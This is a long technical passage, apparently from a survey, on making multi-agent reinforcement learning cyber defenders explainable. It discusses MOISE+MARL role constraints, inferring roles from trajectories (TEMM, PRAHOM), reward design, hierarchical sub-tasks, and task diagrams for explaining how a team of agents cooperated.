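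Unlike in MOISE+, an obligation here is only a much stronger incentive during training. B must commit to recovery at all hours, so p = 1 for that mission. With ε = 0.1, the software divides the bonus for finding the server clean by 0.1, making it 10 times as large. If the designer had only permitted B to take part, p would be 0 and the software would divide the bonus by 1.1, reducing it to about 0.91 times its original size. The obligation makes the goal eleven times as rewarding as permission would, but B can still ignore it. Saying "B checked the server because it had to" is therefore too strong, unless the role action guide also left B no alternative.

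### What the experiment found

Soulé and colleagues trained agents in four simulated environments. In Predator-Prey, several predators cooperate to catch prey. In Overcooked-AI, agents prepare and serve meals together. In a warehouse simulation, agents transport goods and manage stock. The cyber-defence simulation gives agents obligations such as detecting intrusions or protecting particular drone networks.

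They first trained agents without roles, using four learning algorithms in each environment, and kept the algorithm that earned the most reward. They then used that algorithm to train new agents with roles and goals at hardness 1. If anything, this comparison favours the agents without roles, because the algorithm was chosen for how well it worked with them. In cyber defence the best algorithm was COMA, which estimates how much each agent's action contributed to the team's reward.

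| Environment and algorithm | Reward without → with roles and goals | Organisational fit | Violation rate | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, MADDPG | 200.1 → 245.8 (+23%) | 0.43 → 0.87 | 12.3% → 0 | 0.81 |
| Overcooked-AI, MAPPO | 348.2 → 391.2 (+12%) | 0.48 → 0.91 | 7.1% → 0 | 0.89 |
| Warehouse, Q-Mix | 257.4 → 307.1 (+19%) | 0.50 → 0.90 | 7.8% → 0 | 0.88 |
| Cyber defence, COMA | 162.4 → 188.9 (+16%) | 0.45 → 0.83 | 12.2% → 0 | 0.76 |

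Organisational fit measures how closely the agents' behaviour matches a set of roles and goals inferred from their trajectories. Consistency measures how closely those inferred roles and goals match the ones the designer wrote. The cyber-defence agents had the lowest consistency, which Soulé and colleagues attribute to noise in that environment. Their behaviour still became steadier. The standard deviation of the reward fell from 17.3 to 11.2, and a score for performance in difficult scenarios rose from 0.67 to 0.80.

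The paper's text reports some absolute differences as percentages. It describes the rise in fit from 0.43 to 0.87 in Predator-Prey as 44 per cent, although the score roughly doubled. In cyber defence, fit rose by 0.38, a relative increase of 84 per cent.

The researchers also tested a version with roles but no goals, called AGR+MARL after the simpler Agent/Group/Role model. The results suggest that goals matter more than roles. In Overcooked-AI, roles alone raised the reward from 348.2 to 348.9, while roles and goals together raised it to 391.2. The corresponding figures were 200.1, 208.4 and 245.8 in Predator-Prey, and 257.4, 278.6 and 307.1 in the warehouse. Listing the allowed actions also did little to make the agents behave like an organised team. In each environment, roles alone produced less than a third of the improvement in fit that roles and goals produced together. The comparison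 did not include cyber defence, so it is unclear how much roles alone would help there.

### What zero violations means

At hardness 1, the agents obey their rules because the software masks every forbidden action before they choose, not because they have learned to. Even an untrained agent would have a violation rate of zero. At hardness 0, the paper reports violation rates of 7.1 per cent in Overcooked-AI and 7.8 per cent in the warehouse, exactly the same as for agents trained without roles. These rates do not show how well a penalty works without a mask, or what happens at hardness values between 0 and 1.

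A mask is still useful to an analyst. If B did not restore the login server before checking it, the explanation "its role did not allow that" is faithful, because the software removed the option. This holds only while the mask is in place. MOISE+MARL applies the mask through a wrapper around the training environment, so the agent never has to learn to avoid blocked actions. If engineers put the trained policy on a real network without the wrapper, B might well restore the server without checking it first.

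The mask is less useful for explaining why B chose one allowed action over another. Suppose again that B learned to block office traffic whenever it rises sharply, whether or not A has sent a warning. If B's role always allows blocking, training with the mask won't change this habit. The designer could instead allow the block only after a warning, and the analyst could then truthfully say that B would not have blocked the traffic without one. But B would be unable to protect the servers if A missed the malware or the intruder disabled A. A narrower mask explains more of an agent's behaviour but leaves the agent less freedom to find a better response.

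Soulé and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their specifications to cover every observation, which may have biased the results. On a real network, an attacker will eventually cause a situation that no rule covers, so the designer has to choose a default. If the default allows every action, the guarantee fails just when the analyst most needs to know what the agent might do. If it allows only monitoring, an attack may succeed because the agent cannot respond to it. The researchers also expect difficulties where roles change over time, and they found that training time grew almost in proportion to the number of constraints.

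The claim that roles make agents easier to explain is based on the scores above and on the researchers' own observation of agents in environments they could display, such as Predator-Prey. They did not ask analysts to explain or predict what an agent would do. Researchers could test this by showing analysts part of an agent's trajectory, with or without its role and goals, and asking them to predict its next action.

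Later work has applied the framework more widely. *Assisting Multi-Agent System Design with MOISE+ and MARL* turns it into a design method with four activities: modelling the environment, training under organisational constraints, analysing the behaviour that emerges, and transferring the agents to a real system. The method's software platform is CybMASDE, whose *Introduction* lists a company network, a drone swarm and a set of microservices among its test scenarios. Soulé used the same three cases in a doctoral thesis, defended in November 2025. LCIS, the laboratory where Soulé worked, said in its announcement *PhD Defence “On the Organisation of a Multi-Agent Cyberdefense System”* (2025) that the results showed better resilience, adaptability and autonomy than centralised approaches. None of this work measures whether people understand the agents.

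### Whether goal bonuses distort behaviour

Adding rewards to training can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. The malware incident offers an example. Agent A must help with recovery at night and may do so by day. Take the typical rewards from Hicks and colleagues, −2 for a compromised host and −1 for restoring one, and add a goal bonus of 0.5 for restoring an infected PC. At night, with ε = 0.1, the bonus becomes 5. If A lets an intruder infect a PC and then cleans it, the total is

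−2 − 1 + 5 = +2.

A therefore earns more from an infection than from preventing one. By day the bonus is only 0.45, and A loses 2.55 points from the same behaviour. An agent that learned this behaviour would stay within its role and complete its mission repeatedly, so it might even score well on organisational fit. The formula for the goal reward guide may make the problem worse. Once a trajectory contains the sequence that marks a goal as reached, it contains that sequence for the rest of the run, so the formula, taken literally, would add the bonus again at every later step.

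The most relevant evidence on such effects comes from *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), which compares dense and sparse rewards. Dense rewards, such as CAGE's standard reward, combine penalties for compromised machines and for certain actions at every step. Sparse rewards are given only when a particular condition holds. Bates et al. argue that dense rewards assign arbitrary relative weights to unlike things, such as a restored host and a compromised one, and so lead agents to learn worse policies.

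They trained single defenders in two simulators. Yawning Titan represents a network abstractly, here as a line of 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE is a faster version of CAGE 2 with its bugs removed. For each reward and setting, they trained 25 agents and tested each over 1,000 episodes. To compare agents trained with different rewards, they counted compromised machines both during each step and at its end, and used the higher count as the score, because an attacker may compromise a machine and lose it within the same step. The agent's observation contains no trace of such an intrusion, so an analyst reading the trajectory could see B restore a machine that appears to have been clean all along.

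In Yawning Titan, agents with sparse rewards did much better, as long as the reward included something for success.

| Reward in Yawning Titan | Average number of compromised machines |
|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 |
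| −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 |

The last reward failed because a defender incurs the penalty less often as it improves, which leaves it little to learn from. On the network of 50 machines, with the attacker always moving first, both rewards that included +1 for an uncompromised network led to the best possible policy in all 25 training runs. Neither dense reward did so in any run. Every kind of agent did much worse when the order of moves was random.

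The results in MiniCAGE are less clear. Agents that received +1 for keeping the attacker confined to the user machines averaged 1.29 compromised machines, against 1.41 under the standard CAGE reward, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. They also restored machines less often, even though restoring carried no penalty. Attackers gained full control of machines on the enterprise part of the network 1.31 times per episode, compared with 21.80 under the standard reward. But they disrupted the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03, and in the worst 5 per cent of cases they compromised an average of 3.11 machines, compared with 2.02.

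Bates and colleagues consider the sparse policy better aligned with the aims of network security because it confines the attacker to machines with few privileges. But for a team whose objective is to keep an operations server available, as in the malware incident, the standard reward produced the better defender. Which reward is best depends on what the network is for.

Bates and colleagues did not test bonuses for roles and goals, and they did not train teams. They also warn that sparse rewards work well in these simulators partly because each episode starts with little or none of the network compromised, so the agent often receives the reward early in training. Their results show that plausible additions to a reward can make a defender worse, and that this may not be visible in the reward itself, but they don't show that MOISE+MARL's bonuses do harm.

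Extra rewards are known to leave the best policy unchanged if each one equals the change in some score of the state, so that an agent loses by leaving a state whatever it gained by entering it. A goal bonus that an agent keeps does not meet this condition. The designer adds goals to change how the agents behave, but she can't limit the change to what she intended.

The higher rewards in all four of Soulé and colleagues' environments are some evidence against serious distortion. This evidence is stronger if the totals exclude the goal bonuses, which only the agents with goals could collect. The paper describes the reward as a measure of success in the environment's own goals, which suggests that the totals exclude the bonuses, but it gives no formula. A count of compromised hosts and service interruptions, with and without roles, would be better evidence and would mean more to an analyst.

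### Building an agent from named sub-tasks

Hierarchical training avoids goal bonuses. In CAGE 4, a defender chooses among 92 to 242 actions because most types of action have a separate version for each host it guards. Singh and colleagues divide these actions into three named sub-tasks and train a separate sub-policy for each.

| Sub-task | Actions | When the expert rule selects it |
|---|---|---|
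| Investigate | Analyse a host, place a decoy | There are no clear signs of compromise |
| Recover | Remove malicious processes, restore a host | A host shows signs of compromise, such as malicious files |
| Control Traffic | Block or allow traffic between parts of the network | There are signs of compromise in network traffic |

Each of the five defenders has its own master policy, which reads the trajectory and selects a sub-task. The sub-policy for that sub-task then chooses the action, including which host to act on, and receives only the information relevant to its task. The Recover sub-policy, for example, needs information about which hosts show clear signs of compromise, but not about every other alert. This makes the choice of host easier to explain, because an engineer can rule out any information the sub-policy did not receive.

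Training all the policies at once works badly, because a good choice of sub-task looks like a mistake while the sub-policy is still poor. Singh and colleagues therefore first train the sub-policies while a fixed expert rule selects the sub-tasks, then freeze the sub-policies and train a master policy to replace the rule. H-MARL Expert is the version with the fixed rule, and H-MARL Meta is the version with the learned master policy. In the main experiments, both used only the Investigate and Recover sub-tasks.

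They also gave every agent better observations. CybORG reports an alert only once, so they added a memory of past alerts. They also added signs of compromise for each host, ranked by how far the attack had progressed. In a test on agents without a hierarchy, the memory improved the reward by 12 per cent, information on malicious files by a further 42 per cent, and information on visits to decoys by another 11 per cent. All the agents in the comparison below had these additions, so it is fair in this respect.

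CAGE 4's rewards are penalties, so a score closer to zero is better. Around 60 points of each loss come from a part of the network that the defenders cannot protect. The figures are averages over 100 episodes against the standard attacker.

| Defender | Reward | Clean hosts | Useful recoveries | Wasted recoveries | Disruptions of the critical service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −129.5 | 81% | 6.1 | 2.2 | 0.88 |
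| H-MARL Meta | −181.6 | 77% | 5.8 | 3.7 | 1.14 |
| One learned policy per agent, no hierarchy | −180.0 | 77% | 10.5 | 28.0 | 1.54 |
| Hierarchy with all policies trained at once | −255.6 | 85% | 3.4 | 5.8 | 1.93 |

H-MARL Expert also earned the best reward against three other attackers: one stealthy, one aggressive and one that concentrated on the critical service. H-MARL Meta did better than the agents without a hierarchy against the aggressive attacker, but worse against the other two. However, its master policy learned three to five times faster than a single policy trained from scratch.

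The other columns show differences that are not visible in the reward. H-MARL Meta and the agents without a hierarchy have almost the same reward, but the agents without a hierarchy carried out 28 recoveries per episode on uninfected hosts. Only 27 per cent of their recoveries were useful, compared with 61 per cent for H-MARL Meta. This difference would matter to a manager whose staff lose service whenever an agent restores a machine. The defenders trained all at once kept the most hosts clean but had the worst reward and allowed the most disruptions of the critical service. Bates and colleagues criticise this study for using CAGE's standard dense reward and judging agents by it. Their criticism of the reward is fair, but the study's other measures partly provide the broader evaluation they ask for.

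The hierarchy can also explain part of a single decision. If an H-MARL Expert agent restores a host, an analyst can say that it chose recovery over investigation because it had found signs of compromise. That explanation is faithful because a fixed rule made the choice. The rule does not explain why the agent picked one infected host over another, or why it restored the host when removing a malicious process might have been enough, because a learned sub-policy makes those choices. With H-MARL Meta, the log can still show that the agent selected "recover", but the reason is in the master policy's weights.

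A sub-task label also explains less than a role or a mission. All five defenders have the same sub-tasks, so the label cannot explain why one of them acted and not another. "Recover" names a kind of action but not the service the recovery was for. The behaviour behind a label can also vary. Singh and colleagues found that Investigate learned a different strategy for each attacker, while Recover could stay much the same. An analyst who has learned what Investigate usually does may have to relearn it after engineers retrain the agent.

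The expert rule worked least well for blocking traffic, the action that caused the outage in the malware incident. Blocking always disrupts users to some extent, so a rule that blocks whenever a certain sign appears is too blunt. When Singh and colleagues added Control Traffic, they had the rule choose at random if no host showed signs of compromise, picking Investigate 75 per cent of the time and Control Traffic 25 per cent. Training became unstable under this rule, while H-MARL Meta quickly reached a steady performance. If an agent following the random rule blocked the office's traffic, the accurate explanation would be that it chose traffic control over investigating by chance. There would have been a reason for H-MARL Meta's choice, but an analyst could not have read it.

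## Working out roles and goals from recorded behaviour

When agents have learned without role constraints or named sub-tasks, an analyst has only their trajectories as evidence, but can still look for regularities in them. For example, one agent might warn its neighbour in every run before it restores anything, and the neighbour might nearly always respond with a block. The team has then divided the work without being instructed to. Soulé and colleagues call such regularities implicit roles and goals. Their MOISE+MARL framework includes a method for finding them, Trajectory-based Evaluation in MOISE+MARL (TEMM).

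TEMM produces roles, goals, missions, obligations and permissions in MOISE+ terms, so a program could annotate a log with them as it would with a designer's specification. Unlike a designer's rules, however, the inferred specification only summarises what the agents did in some recorded runs. Soulé and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that every team of trained agents resembles an organisation.

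### Finding roles in common sequences

TEMM analyses trajectories recorded over many test episodes after training. It defines a role as a policy whose trajectories all contain a "common longest sequence". Two invented trajectories of agent A, the host responder in the malware incident, illustrate this. Each entry gives what A observed and what it then did.

| Step | First night | Second night |
|---|---|---|
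| 1 | Alert → inspect PC | Quiet → monitor |
| 2 | Malware found → warn B | Alert → inspect PC |
| 3 | Traffic blocked → restore PC | Malware found → warn B |
| 4 | PC clean → monitor | No block yet → monitor |
| 5 | | Traffic blocked → restore PC |
| 6 | | PC clean → monitor |

Soulé and colleagues don't specify whether a common sequence may skip steps. If it may, all four steps of the first night reappear in the same order in the second, and the sequence has length four. If it must be unbroken, the longest matches have length two. These are inspecting and warning, then restoring and monitoring, separated by the single step in which A waited for the block.

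The next step is hierarchical clustering. The software starts with each trajectory in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. It records the merges in a tree diagram called a dendrogram. Someone then has to choose the height at which to cut the tree, and each branch below the cut becomes a role.

This requires a measure of distance between trajectories. The paper gives no formula, but a simple one would be

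distance = 1 − (length of the common sequence) / (length of the longer trajectory).

The distance between A's two nights is then 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 if the sequence may skip steps, and 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 if it may not. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first version puts both nights in one role, but the second puts them in two, and an analyst might conclude that A had changed roles between the nights.

The labels on observations and actions also affect the result. In the table, "alert" means an alert on any PC. If the engineer had labelled each PC separately, and the malware was on a different PC each night, hardly any steps would match and each run would look unique. Broader labels have the opposite effect of making agents look alike.

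TEMM also infers which roles inherit from others. According to the paper, a role inherits from another if its common sequence is contained in the other role's. This appears to be backwards, because in MOISE+ the specialised role inherits from the general one. For example, if all defenders inspect after an alert, and host responders inspect, warn and restore, the defender's sequence is contained in the host responder's. The printed definition would therefore make "defender" a special kind of host responder.

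### From joint observations to goals and rules

TEMM infers roles from the trajectories of individual agents and goals from the trajectories of the whole team. For each run, it draws a graph in which each point is a joint observation, meaning everything the agents observe at one moment, and arrows link each joint observation to the next. It then merges the graphs of all runs into one and looks for goals among the joint observations that successful runs have in common.

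To find these, TEMM turns each joint observation into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and groups the vectors with K-means. The engineer chooses a number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. In this way it reduces the total

J = Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − μⱼ‖²,

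where μⱼ is the centre of group j and the inner sum runs over the vectors x in that group. The groups show which paths the team tends to follow. TEMM then picks some joint observations on each path as goals. One option is to take the narrowest point, where the agents seem to move on together. Another is to sample evenly along paths that vary little from run to run.

In the malware incident, the team sometimes restores the PC first and sometimes checks the login server first. The paths through the graph split after B blocks the traffic and rejoin when B reopens it. TEMM could reasonably pick "traffic blocked" and "normal service back" as goals, which closely match g₁ and g₂ in the written specification. It would not recover the middle of the plan, where the agents can do two tasks in parallel, because it infers only sequences and choices. It would show the two tasks as a choice between two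 orders.

A narrow point is not always a state the agents were trying to reach. Every successful response to malware passes through the state "a PC is infected", so a method based on what successful runs share could list the infection as a goal. Soulé and colleagues advise users to study the results and remove such disturbances by hand, so the method relies on someone who already understands the task fairly well.

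Distance between vectors is also a poor measure of how much a difference matters on a network. Suppose each entry is 0 or 1. Two joint observations that differ only in whether the operations server is running have a squared distance of 1, while two that differ only in alerts on three office PCs have a squared distance of 3. K-means therefore treats the first pair as more alike, even though the purpose of the defence is to keep the server running. An engineer can correct this by giving the server more weight, but then she has put her knowledge of the objective into the analysis that was supposed to discover it.

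A mission is the set of goals that one or more agents achieve. In the last step, TEMM infers the rules. It records an obligation if agents in a role achieve the goals of one mission and no others during a certain period, and a permission if they may also achieve other goals in that period.

These definitions do not always reproduce the rules a designer wrote. Agent B must commit to both "contain" and "recover" at all hours. Because it achieves goals from both in the same period, neither is its only mission, and TEMM would record two permissions rather than obligations unless it had merged the missions into one. The opposite error is possible with Agent A, which may restore PCs by day but does not have to. If restoring was all it happened to do during the recorded days, TEMM would record an obligation. An explanation that A "had to" restore the PC would then be wrong.

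### What organisational fit measures

Soulé and colleagues use TEMM to calculate organisational fit, which they define as a sum of two parts:

organisational fit = structural fit + functional fit.

Structural fit is the gap between the agents' sequences and those of the inferred roles. Functional fit is the gap between the agents' current joint observation and those that make up the inferred goals. (The paper calls both gaps "structural" where it defines them, but it later refers to one structural and one functional part.)

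A gap should be small when behaviour matches the roles well. Yet the reported scores roughly double when agents train with roles and goals, and the paper treats the increase as an improvement. The researchers must have converted the gaps into scores, but they give no formula. If they subtracted the average gap from 1, gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 would give a fit of 0.85. If they instead added two scores that each run from 0 to 1, the maximum would be 2, and the best result, 0.91, would be less than half of that.

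CybMASDE's *Command-Line Interface (CLI) Reference* lists organisational fit as "org_fit", alongside reward and stability, but gives no formula or scale. CybMASDE's *Python Library Reference* shows how to request the score but doesn't define it either. Higher scores are probably better, but an analyst can't convert the cyber-defence agents' score of 0.83 into, for example, the share of actions that a role accounts for.

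The clustering settings also affect the measured fit, because TEMM measures the gap between agents and roles it inferred from those same agents. The gap shrinks as the number of groups grows. If every trajectory had its own role, the structural gap would be zero, and the roles would explain nothing. Soulé and colleagues chose the settings by hand and do not state whether they used the same ones for agents trained with and without roles. If the settings differed, some of the increase in fit could come from the analysis rather than the agents.

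Agents trained without roles also scored surprisingly similarly on very different tasks. They scored 0.48 in Overcooked-AI, where cooking, chopping and serving are natural specialities, and 0.45 in cyber defence. Either the agents organised themselves to about the same degree on each task, or the score is not very sensitive to differences in how teams divide their work.

### What an earlier method found among drone defenders

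Soulé and colleagues had earlier tried to infer organisations from behaviour with an algorithm called PRAHOM (Partial Relations with Agent History and Organization Model). It was the core of a design method, AOMEA, in which engineers train agents in a simulator, study how the agents organise themselves, and use what they learn to write new agents by hand.

PRAHOM starts from patterns that the designer associates with a role. In one example, an agent that observes "order received" and then applies the order or does nothing is a "follower". The software compares trajectories with these patterns. It also looks for further roles by clustering sequences, counting how often agents take each action, and plotting trajectories to see which lie close together. For goals, it looks for observations that agents in the same role share and for states after which the reward improves. In the published example,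 it infers the roles and goals from five episodes.

The researchers tested it in four environments. The table's third column is for agents trained with some organisational rules, and the last is for agents trained with none.

| Environment | Training time without rules, relative to training with some | Performance stability | Roles that emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistonball: pistons move a ball across the screen | 4.7 | 0.90 | Clear |
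| Predator-prey, with a leader among the predators | 6.3 | 0.78 | Built into the environment |
| Knights and archers fight zombies | 4.0 | 0.71 | Built into the environment |
| CAGE Challenge 3: defenders on a drone network | 12.0 | 0.36 | None clear |

In Pistonball, most trajectories lay close together, and the researchers concluded that the pistons share a single role. This is sensible, since every piston has the same job, and it supports the method slightly, because a method that always found several roles would have failed here. The other two games are easier. Knights approached the zombies and archers kept away from them, but knights and archers already have different weapons.

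The drone defenders showed no clear common role. The low stability figure suggests that they also had trouble finding a strategy that worked under varied conditions, though its exact meaning is uncertain. The paper describes stability as the average result divided by the maximum, but scores in CAGE 3 are negative, so this ratio cannot be less than 1. If the researchers inverted the ratio for this environment, the average loss was about 2.8 times the smallest loss.

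PRAHOM found two patterns among the drones. Drones that sent messages often seemed to attract their neighbours' suspicion, and a defender within radio range of a suspected drone tended to switch off its communication and reactivate it later. The researchers discarded results they considered noise and used the rest to write a simple decision tree. Defenders following this hand-written tree scored about −2000, which the researchers describe as close to the five best scores in the challenge.

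The decision tree is easier to explain than the agents it came from, because an analyst can cite its rules as the actual reasons for what a drone does. But the tree lacks whatever else the trained agents had learned that nobody noticed or could put into words.

It is less clear how much PRAHOM contributed to the score. A security engineer might well have thought of cutting off contact with a suspect drone without the help of trained agents, and the researchers expected beforehand that the agents might isolate compromised drones. To measure what the inferred patterns added, they would need to compare the tree with one written by equally skilled engineers who had not seen the patterns.

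### The thesis and the CybMASDE platform

Soulé's doctoral thesis combines training under constraints and inference from behaviour in one design method. According to LCIS, it treats the design of a defence team as constrained optimisation, that is, finding the policies that maximise reward while respecting the organisation specified by the designer. The method analyses the trained agents to infer their implicit roles and goals. After transferring the agents to the real system, it keeps updating both the agents and the model of their environment.

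LCIS gives no figures for the thesis's three test cases. Separate results would be useful because clear roles might emerge on a company network, where machines have different functions, even if they did not emerge among near-identical drones.

The *Architecture* documentation for CybMASDE, the thesis's software platform, describes how inference would fit into an engineer's work. The software collects trajectories from agents in operation. Once it has enough, it trains a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agents will observe next and so serves as a simulator. It then trains the agents in this simulator under MOISE+MARL's constraints and runs Auto-TEMM, an automated version of TEMM, on their trajectories. The user sees the inferred roles and goals and can correct them before the next round of training. When the rounds end, the new policy replaces the old one.

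By default, CybMASDE asks the user to validate what it has inferred, and the user can set a threshold between 0 and 1 for how representative a pattern must be. But it also has an option to accept inferred specifications automatically, which could turn a mistaken inference into a rule. Suppose Auto-TEMM picks up a chance pattern in which B restores its login server only at night, and the next round imposes that as a constraint. B will then restore the server only at night, and every later analysis will correctly report that it does, although nobody decided that this was a good way to defend a server.

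Auto-TEMM may examine trajectories generated in the world model, so the inferred roles could describe how agents behave in a learned imitation of the network rather than on the network itself. Because new policies keep replacing old ones, a role inferred last month may also describe an agent that is no longer running. Each role would need a record of the policy version and the runs it came from. The number of rounds depends on the average reward, its standard deviation, a set maximum and the user's choice to continue, but the process doesn't test whether the user understands the agents better.

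### Roles that emerge during training

TEMM and PRAHOM infer roles after training, whereas ROMA, which Tonghan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes agents form roles while they learn. According to Soulé and colleagues, agents with similar roles then share their learning and specialise in certain sub-tasks.

In ROMA, a role is a vector that each agent computes from its own observation, with some randomness. A second neural network uses this vector to set the parameters with which the agent values its possible actions, so agents with similar vectors behave similarly. Besides increasing the team's reward, training aims to increase the mutual information between an agent's role and its trajectory, which is a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. It also encourages agents to differ in either their roles or their behaviour, so that the team doesn't settle into a single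 pattern.

Unlike TEMM's roles, ROMA's therefore help to produce the agent's actions. An engineer could replace A's role vector with B's in a simulator, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether A starts to behave like a gatekeeper. If it does, the role is a cause of the behaviour and not just a summary of it.

The role is harder to interpret, because it is a vector with no name. Training makes roles recognisable to a neural network from trajectories, but the network may rely on differences that mean nothing to a person. The vector also depends on the current observation and can change from one step to the next, whereas an analyst would normally expect a role to last through an incident. To call some region of the vectors "gatekeeper", she would have to look at what agents with those vectors do and choose a word for it. TEMM requires the same interpretation.

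Later methods use roles for other purposes. Roco (2024) uses them to organise communication between agents. CORD (2025) aims to train agents that can cooperate with unfamiliar partners by having a higher-level controller assign varied roles. Soulé and colleagues group CORD with hierarchical methods and argue that work on roles, including Roco, generally lacks a systematic way to measure how well a team's behaviour fits those roles. A role that improves communication or cooperation may still mean nothing to a human reader, so such improvements are not evidence that analysts can understand what the agents are doing.

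CybMASDE offers ROMA as one of its training algorithms, so an engineer could train a team with ROMA, run Auto-TEMM on the trajectories, and check whether the clusters group the agents the same way as ROMA's role vectors. Some agreement is likely, since ROMA trains its roles to be recognisable from trajectories. Clear disagreement would be more informative, because it would mean that TEMM had grouped the agents by something other than the roles that shaped their behaviour.

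### How to test an inferred role

The main evidence for TEMM is the consistency score, which compares the roles and goals TEMM infers with the designer's. But the agents being analysed were trained with a mask that blocked every forbidden action. For example, if B may restore its server only after a check has found malware, every trajectory in which B restores the server contains that check first. TEMM's inferences therefore partly reflect the mask, and Soulé and colleagues describe the result fairly modestly, as showing internal consistency.

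To see how much of the score comes from the mask, researchers could run agents that choose at random among the actions their roles allow, apply TEMM to their trajectories, and calculate the same score. If random agents reached 0.70 in cyber defence, the reported 0.76 would be unimpressive, but if they reached only 0.30, TEMM would have found a lot that the agents had learned for themselves.

Testing TEMM on teams whose roles are known but not enforced would be better still. An engineer could write several defenders by hand, give each a definite job, and have someone else apply TEMM without knowing the jobs. Some teams should have no division of labour, to check whether TEMM produces one anyway. For each team, the person running TEMM should vary the cut height, the number of groups and the labels, and report which roles remain. A role that appears at only one setting probably reflects that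 setting more than the agents' behaviour.

None of this checks whether the name a person gives a cluster is accurate. Suppose TEMM groups all the runs in which B blocks office traffic soon after A finds malware. One analyst might call this role "gatekeeper" and expect B to respond to warnings, while another might call it "traffic limiter" and expect B to respond to volume. Both names fit the recorded runs, because malware outbreaks usually bring both a warning and a surge in traffic. If B still blocks traffic when an engineer replays the incident without the warning, the name "gatekeeper" is wrong.

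Testing the inferred roles against new attackers would also be useful. Agents may learn a different strategy for each attacker, as Singh and colleagues' Investigate sub-policy did, so roles inferred from runs against one attacker may not describe the same team after it is retrained against another.

Until such tests exist, an analyst can make limited use of inferred roles by keeping the counts behind them. She can check a statement like "In 47 of 50 recorded runs against this attacker, A warned B before restoring a PC" and pass it on to a colleague. Calling A "the host responder" also suggests that A will warn B next time, which the recorded runs alone can't establish.

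## Explaining how several agents worked together

An inferred role describes what one agent usually does, but an analyst who supervises a team also needs to know how the agents' actions relate to each other. Putting descriptions of each agent's usual behaviour side by side can mislead her. Suppose an engineer records 100 runs in which agent A guards the office PCs and agent B guards the servers.

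| Runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Restores the infected PC at once | Keeps monitoring |
| 30 | Restores the infected PC at once | Checks its server |
| 20 | Warns B and waits | Blocks office traffic |
| 20 | Keeps inspecting the PC | Blocks office traffic |

Agent A most often restores the PC at once (60 runs), and agent B most often blocks traffic (40 runs). A summary of each agent's most common behaviour would therefore describe a team that restores and blocks together, which did not happen in any run.

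*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) points out this weakness in explanations that show each agent's most likely sequence separately. It instead combines all the agents' trajectories from one run into a single diagram, which shows which agents completed each task, which tasks they did together, and which tasks came before others.

### Building a diagram of the team's tasks

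The method assumes that the agents have no common clock and that all participants in a joint task complete it at the same moment. Each agent's log gives the order of its own tasks, but two logs can be lined up only at a joint task.

The software takes every agent's trajectory from one run and reduces each to a list of completed tasks, which it infers from the trajectory's rewards and changes of state. It then draws a Hasse diagram, a graph in which each point is a task labelled with the agents that completed it and each arrow leads from an earlier task to a later one.

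1. Draw an empty starting point.
2. Go through one agent's list in order. If a task is already in the diagram, add the agent's name to it. If not, draw a new point.
3. Draw an arrow to the task from the agent's previous task, or from the starting point if it is the agent's first.
4. Do the same for every other agent.
5. Remove any arrow that a longer route makes unnecessary. If arrows lead from X to Y and from Y to Z, a direct arrow from X to Z adds nothing.

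Boggess and colleagues prove that the resulting diagram is correct and complete. For any path ρ through the diagram, let ρⁱ be the tasks on it that agent i completed. The diagram is correct if, for every path and every agent, ρⁱ is either empty or in the same order as agent i's own list. It is complete if every agent has some path for which ρⁱ is its whole list. Correctness holds because the arrows follow each agent's own order, so no path can reverse it. The diagram is complete because every pair of consecutive tasks gets an arrow, and step 5 removes an arrow only if another route remains.

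The guarantees of correctness and completeness cover only the order of each agent's own tasks, so a diagram can meet both without showing whether agent A's last task came before agent B's.

The guarantees also depend on how the engineer labels the tasks. If B blocks traffic, reopens it and blocks it again, both blocks become the same point in the diagram and the arrows form a loop, so the engineer has to number the blocks. If A restores a PC and B restores a server, but both tasks are listed only as "restore machine", the diagram will show a joint task that never happened. Defenders in CAGE 4 act over 500 steps and repeat the same few actions, so both problems would come up often.

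The computation is fast. With N agents and T tasks, the number of operations grows at worst as N·T² + T⁴, or about 162,000 for five agents and 20 tasks. In the experiments, the software processed 100 runs in under a second.

The diagrams are also small, but each covers only one run. In a search-and-rescue simulation with nine robots and seven tasks, each diagram had 8 points, while a set of separate graphs for the robots had 534 and covered 100 runs. All 100 runs produced different diagrams, so showing every one would take 800 points. Boggess and colleagues suggest using the most frequent diagram to represent what a team is likely to do, but in this case every diagram occurred once. The method is better suited to reviewing one incident than to describing how a team usually behaves.

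### The malware incident as a diagram

In the malware incident, A finds an infected PC and warns B, which blocks office traffic until the danger is over. If A's warning to B counts as a joint task, the two lists are:

- A: inspect the PC, warning, restore the PC;
- B: warning, block traffic, check the server, reopen traffic.

Agent C keeps watch throughout but never completes a task, so it does not appear. The algorithm produces a diagram that splits after the warning:

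- start → PC inspected (A) → warning (A and B);
- warning → PC restored (A);
- warning → traffic blocked (B) → server checked (B) → traffic reopened (B).

B's list also creates an arrow from the start to the warning, but step 5 removes it because the route through A's inspection already connects them.

The analyst can see that both agents responded after the warning. But no path connects "PC restored" with "traffic reopened", so the diagram is the same whichever happened first. This is the order she most needs to know, because if B reopened the traffic while the PC was still infected, the malware could have reached the servers.

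A second message would settle the matter if A told B that the PC was clean and B received this before reopening the traffic. The message would be another joint task, after "PC restored" and before "traffic reopened". Treating a message as a joint task assumes that it arrives at once. On a slow link, the engineer should record sending and receiving as separate tasks, with an arrow between them.

Messages between trained agents may also be hard to label. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025) trained defenders in CybORG that learn what to send each other while they learn their tactics, so somebody would have to work out which signals amount to a warning.

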